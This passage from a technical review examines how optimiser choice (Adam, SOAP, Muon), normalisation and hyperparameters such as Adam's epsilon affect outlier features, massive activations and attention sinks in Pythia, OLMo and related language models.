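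By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update separately. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to (3, 4), even if the update is computed in rotated coordinates. Adam divides each entry by its own size, giving a change proportional to (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam's change is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Adam's update therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

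Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested the optimizer's effect by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, but it comes from one very small model.

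*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. Elhage and colleagues found no change in loss when they rotated only the residual stream. The results may differ because Adam benefits from the coordinates of other parts of the model, such as individual neurons.

### Kurtosis in Pythia

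He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, followed a different version of kurtosis through Pythia's checkpoints. Let X_αj be coordinate *j* at token α, with *n* tokens and *d* coordinates. They first compute the root mean square of each coordinate over all tokens:

s_j = √((1/n) Σ_α X_αj²)

The kurtosis is then

Kurt(X) = ((1/d) Σ_j s_j⁴) / ((1/d) Σ_j s_j²)²

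This measure is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and approaches *d* if one is much larger than the rest. It rose during training in the Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The curves cover the first 100,000 steps, but the paper does not state when the rise begins.

This kurtosis measure can't distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. If 2,048 tokens each have 1,024 coordinates of size 1, changing one coordinate to 1,000 at a single token raises the kurtosis from 1 to about 108. Changing that coordinate to 22 at every token instead raises it to about 106. An onset date based on kurtosis could therefore refer to either.

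The team also derived a link between kurtosis and how alike the tokens' vectors are. If X is scaled so that its average squared entry is 1, then

n²d · Kurt(X) + Σ_(i≠j) (XᵀX)_ij² = Σ_(α,β) (XXᵀ)_αβ²

The right-hand side is nd² when the tokens' vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and rises to n²d² when they are identical. More similar vectors therefore allow a higher kurtosis, but the increase can instead appear in the second term on the left, which measures correlations between coordinates.

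In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar vectors, and kurtosis and similarity peaked at about the same time. Outlier coordinates may cause this similarity. For example, if 767 coordinates of each token's vector are randomly 1 or −1 and one is always 60, the vectors of two tokens typically have a cosine similarity of 0.82.

### Changing the block and the optimiser

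He, Noci and colleagues trained their own models to see what reduces the outliers. Changing the type of normalisation didn't help, as outliers formed with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm and when the normalisation came after the addition to the stream. Kurtosis was highest in a model whose normalisation had no learned gains, so the lack of gains in the first OLMo generation is unlikely to have reduced its outliers.

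Removing the normalisation layers did lower kurtosis. The team's *Outlier Protected* block, which has no such layers, shrinks what each block adds to the stream and, in most experiments, normalises queries and keys to keep attention stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, it predicted text as well as the standard design (both had a perplexity of 13.9), and its kurtosis stayed below about 20. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 within 6 billion tokens in the standard design but stayed below 10 in the new one.

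The inputs to the output matrix were an exception, with similar kurtosis in both designs. The team suggests that outliers there partly reflect the task itself. This fits the evidence that last-layer outlier dimensions raise the predicted probability of frequent words in both Pythia-12B and OLMo-2-13B.

The table shows average kurtosis in models with 125 million parameters after about 12 billion tokens. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last returns ε to its original value. *Gated attention* is an earlier design meant to prevent outliers.

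| Training settings | Standard block | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Peak learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| Adam's ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

(The paper's plots go below 1, the formula's minimum, so the published values may have a constant subtracted.)

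SOAP runs AdamW in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. In the standard block, it cut kurtosis from 43.6 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.19 to 14.80, so the drop in kurtosis didn't come from the model learning less.

The constant ε appears in the denominator of Adam's update:

update = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is the average recent gradient of a weight and v is its average squared gradient. A larger ε mainly shrinks the updates of weights with small gradients. At 125 million parameters, raising ε cut kurtosis by 29% in the standard block, 44% with gated attention and 50% in the Outlier Protected block. The effect on the standard block was much larger at 7 billion parameters, where kurtosis peaked below 10 instead of exceeding 600, but the model learned much more slowly.

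The results on outliers held for code, books, Wikipedia and web text. This is some evidence that whether outliers form depends less on the training text than on the optimiser.

### A trillion tokens without the usual outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, removed the outliers from a LLaMA-style model with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced Adam with an optimiser called Muon for everything except the embeddings. Muon writes the averaged gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ their strengths, and then approximately sets all the strengths to one:

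UΣVᵀ → UVᵀ

Muon works the same way when the coordinates are rotated. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) likewise groups Muon with gradient descent, and places Adam among the methods that depend on the choice of coordinates.

Replacing Adam with Muon only reduced excess kurtosis from 1,819 to 1,575 after 100 billion tokens. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced it to 361. Park's team then made two further changes: a single gain for all coordinates in each normalisation layer, and a learned matrix next to the embeddings that can spread their outliers over many coordinates. Excess kurtosis was 67 with one of these changes alone and 703 with the other alone. With both, it was 0.04, and it stayed near zero in a run of 1 trillion tokens.

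These results suggest that several parts of the recipe can each produce outliers. Elhage and colleagues found that outliers still appear without separate gains, but they kept Adam. Park and colleagues found that outliers also appear when most of the network is trained without Adam, if separate gains remain. The scaling of weights and updates may also be a cause. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports outliers in the block inputs of standard models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but not in those of its differently scaled models. It does not identify the mechanism.

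Attention sinks remained in Park's model although it had no massive activations, as in some of the models that Gu and colleagues trained.

Pythia and OLMo were both trained with versions of Adam, so the difference between Adam and Muon can't explain why the two families differ. Any effect of the optimiser must come from its settings.

### What changed in OLMo 2

Walsh and colleagues changed the recipe because loss and gradient size spiked frequently during the training of OLMo-0424, a later version of the first generation. To compare settings, they used a *spike score*, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations away from the average of the previous 1,000.

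| Setting | OLMo-0424 | OLMo 2 | Effect in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | smaller in wider models and, for output matrices, in later layers | standard deviation of 0.02 everywhere | gradient spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03 |
| Normalisation | inputs of attention and MLP | outputs, plus queries and keys | gradient spike score fell from 0.108 to 0.069 |
| Weight decay on embeddings | yes | no | spike score fell from 0.16 to 0.092 |
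| Adam's ε | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | gradients settled sooner and stayed smaller |

Normalising outputs and normalising queries and keys gave good results only when used together. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) explains that normalising after attention can make training diverge if the attention scores grow too large, and that normalising queries and keys prevents this.

Walsh and colleagues also measured how activations grow over depth, but only in untrained models. They ran 50 documents through each one and averaged the vectors at the first layer (v) and the last (v′). The *growth exponent* is

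λ = (1/number of layers) · log(|v′| / |v|)

An exponent of zero means no growth, and the 4.5% growth per layer in trained GPT-2 XL corresponds to an exponent of 0.044. OLMo 2's starting weights gave exponents closer to zero at every width tested. But averaging the vectors before taking the length leaves only what they have in common. The comparison also doesn't show how norms grow after training.

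The old initialization scheme helps explain why weights shrank in OLMo 7B 0724. At a width of 4,096, it gives the matrices that read from the stream a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Typical weights in the finished first-generation model are about 0.003. If these models all used the scheme of OLMo-0424, many of their weights started well above their final size. In OLMo 2, by contrast, weights start at 0.02 and typically end near 0.017.

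The old ε may explain the late attention sinks. OLMo 1B 0724 is from the generation before the change, so it probably used 10⁻⁵. If the gradient of a model with 1.2 billion parameters has a norm of 0.1, the root mean square of its entries is 0.1/√(1.2 × 10⁹), or about 3 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 10⁻⁵ would then shrink a typical update to less than a quarter of its normal size. The effect is stronger in larger models because their gradient is spread over more weights. This would also explain why ε mattered more in the 7-billion-parameter experiment than in the small one.

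Gu and colleagues found that a lower learning rate delays sinks, so smaller updates should too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that Pythia's large channels depend on Adam amplifying small, persistent gradients, and a large ε weakens that amplification. This explanation is still a guess. One could test it by training Pythia-1B with each value of ε for the first 3,000 steps, by which point sinks normally appear. Each run would use about 2% of the original training's compute.

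Ettinger and colleagues kept most of these settings in OLMo 3, with "largely identical hyperparameters". *ArchSpace* (2026) and Shirin Abkenar and colleagues confirm that the normalisation is the same as in OLMo 2. The peak learning rates at 7 and 32 billion parameters and the 2,000-step warm-up also stayed the same. The main differences in pretraining are the data, a context twice as long (8,192 tokens) and a limited attention range in three of every four layers. Comparing OLMo 2 with OLMo 3 would therefore leave fewer possible causes for any difference than comparing either with Pythia.

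### Norms that depend on settings

*Learnable Multipliers* explains why the sizes of weights can differ between recipes even if the models learn the same things. Random noise in the gradients makes weights grow, and weight decay shrinks them. Once the two balance, the size of a weight matrix W follows

|W| ∝ √(η/μ)

where η is the learning rate and μ the strength of weight decay. AdamW fed with purely random gradients produced nearly the same growth curve as real training for the output matrix.

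The balance takes time to establish, and Pythia's larger models don't train long enough to reach it. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ημ at each step, where η is the learning rate and μ is the weight decay coefficient. For Pythia-6.9B, η is at most 0.00012 and μ is 0.01, so weight decay could shrink a weight by at most 16% over all 143,000 steps. In Pythia-70M, which has a higher learning rate, it could shrink a weight by up to 76%. This fits Conjecture's finding that weight norms declined less in larger models. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, η peaks at 0.0003 and μ is 0.1, so weight decay could shrink a weight by 63% in about 33,000 steps at the peak rate. A peak in weight norms at a certain step therefore partly reflects these settings.

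Normalisation allows residual norms to drift upwards, and weight decay can also determine whether they do. *Learnable Multipliers* added trainable factors that scale the weight matrices, and a weight decay of just 0.002 on these factors suppressed the drift. Two models could therefore predict equally well even if residual norms grow in only one of them.

Growth over depth depends on the architecture too. The exponential growth that *Peri-LN* found in models that normalise only the inputs of attention and the MLP became roughly linear in models that normalise the outputs as well, because each output then has a controlled size β:

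variance after a layer ≈ variance before it + β

The paper counts OLMo 2 as an example of this design, although OLMo 2 normalises only the outputs. The equation should still hold if the learned gains are similar in all layers. In that case, exponential norm growth never occurs in OLMo 2.

### Which timings survive a change of recipe?

| Change | Pythia | Other recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks appear | about 2 billion tokens | 1 to 2 billion in a small LLaMA-style model; 52 to 117 billion in OLMo 1B 0724 |
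| Massive activations appear | about 2 billion tokens | never in Park and colleagues' model |
| Last-layer outlier dimensions become numerous | 4 to 8 billion tokens | before the first public checkpoint of OLMo-2-13B |
| Layers begin to depend on one another | after 2.1 billion tokens | little sign at 4 billion in OLMo-1B |
| Effective rank stops collapsing | about 0.3 billion tokens | after 4.2 billion in OLMo 2 7B |

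Sinks first appear at 1 to 2 billion tokens in both Pythia and a small LLaMA-style model, but not in OLMo. Pythia and the LLaMA-style model have different architectures, but both were trained on the Pile. Massive activations depend even more on the recipe, since the right combination of optimiser and architecture prevents them altogether.

The order of the effective-rank phases is more robust, since it is the same in Pythia and OLMo 2. The dates of the phases differ, but they are not strictly comparable. OLMo 2 uses the smaller ε, so that setting can't explain its late collapse. Its longer warm-up might contribute.

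Last-layer outlier dimensions occur in both Pythia and OLMo, and the Outlier Protected block didn't remove the high kurtosis in the last layer. It is unknown when these dimensions appear during OLMo's training, or when its intrinsic dimension changes direction.
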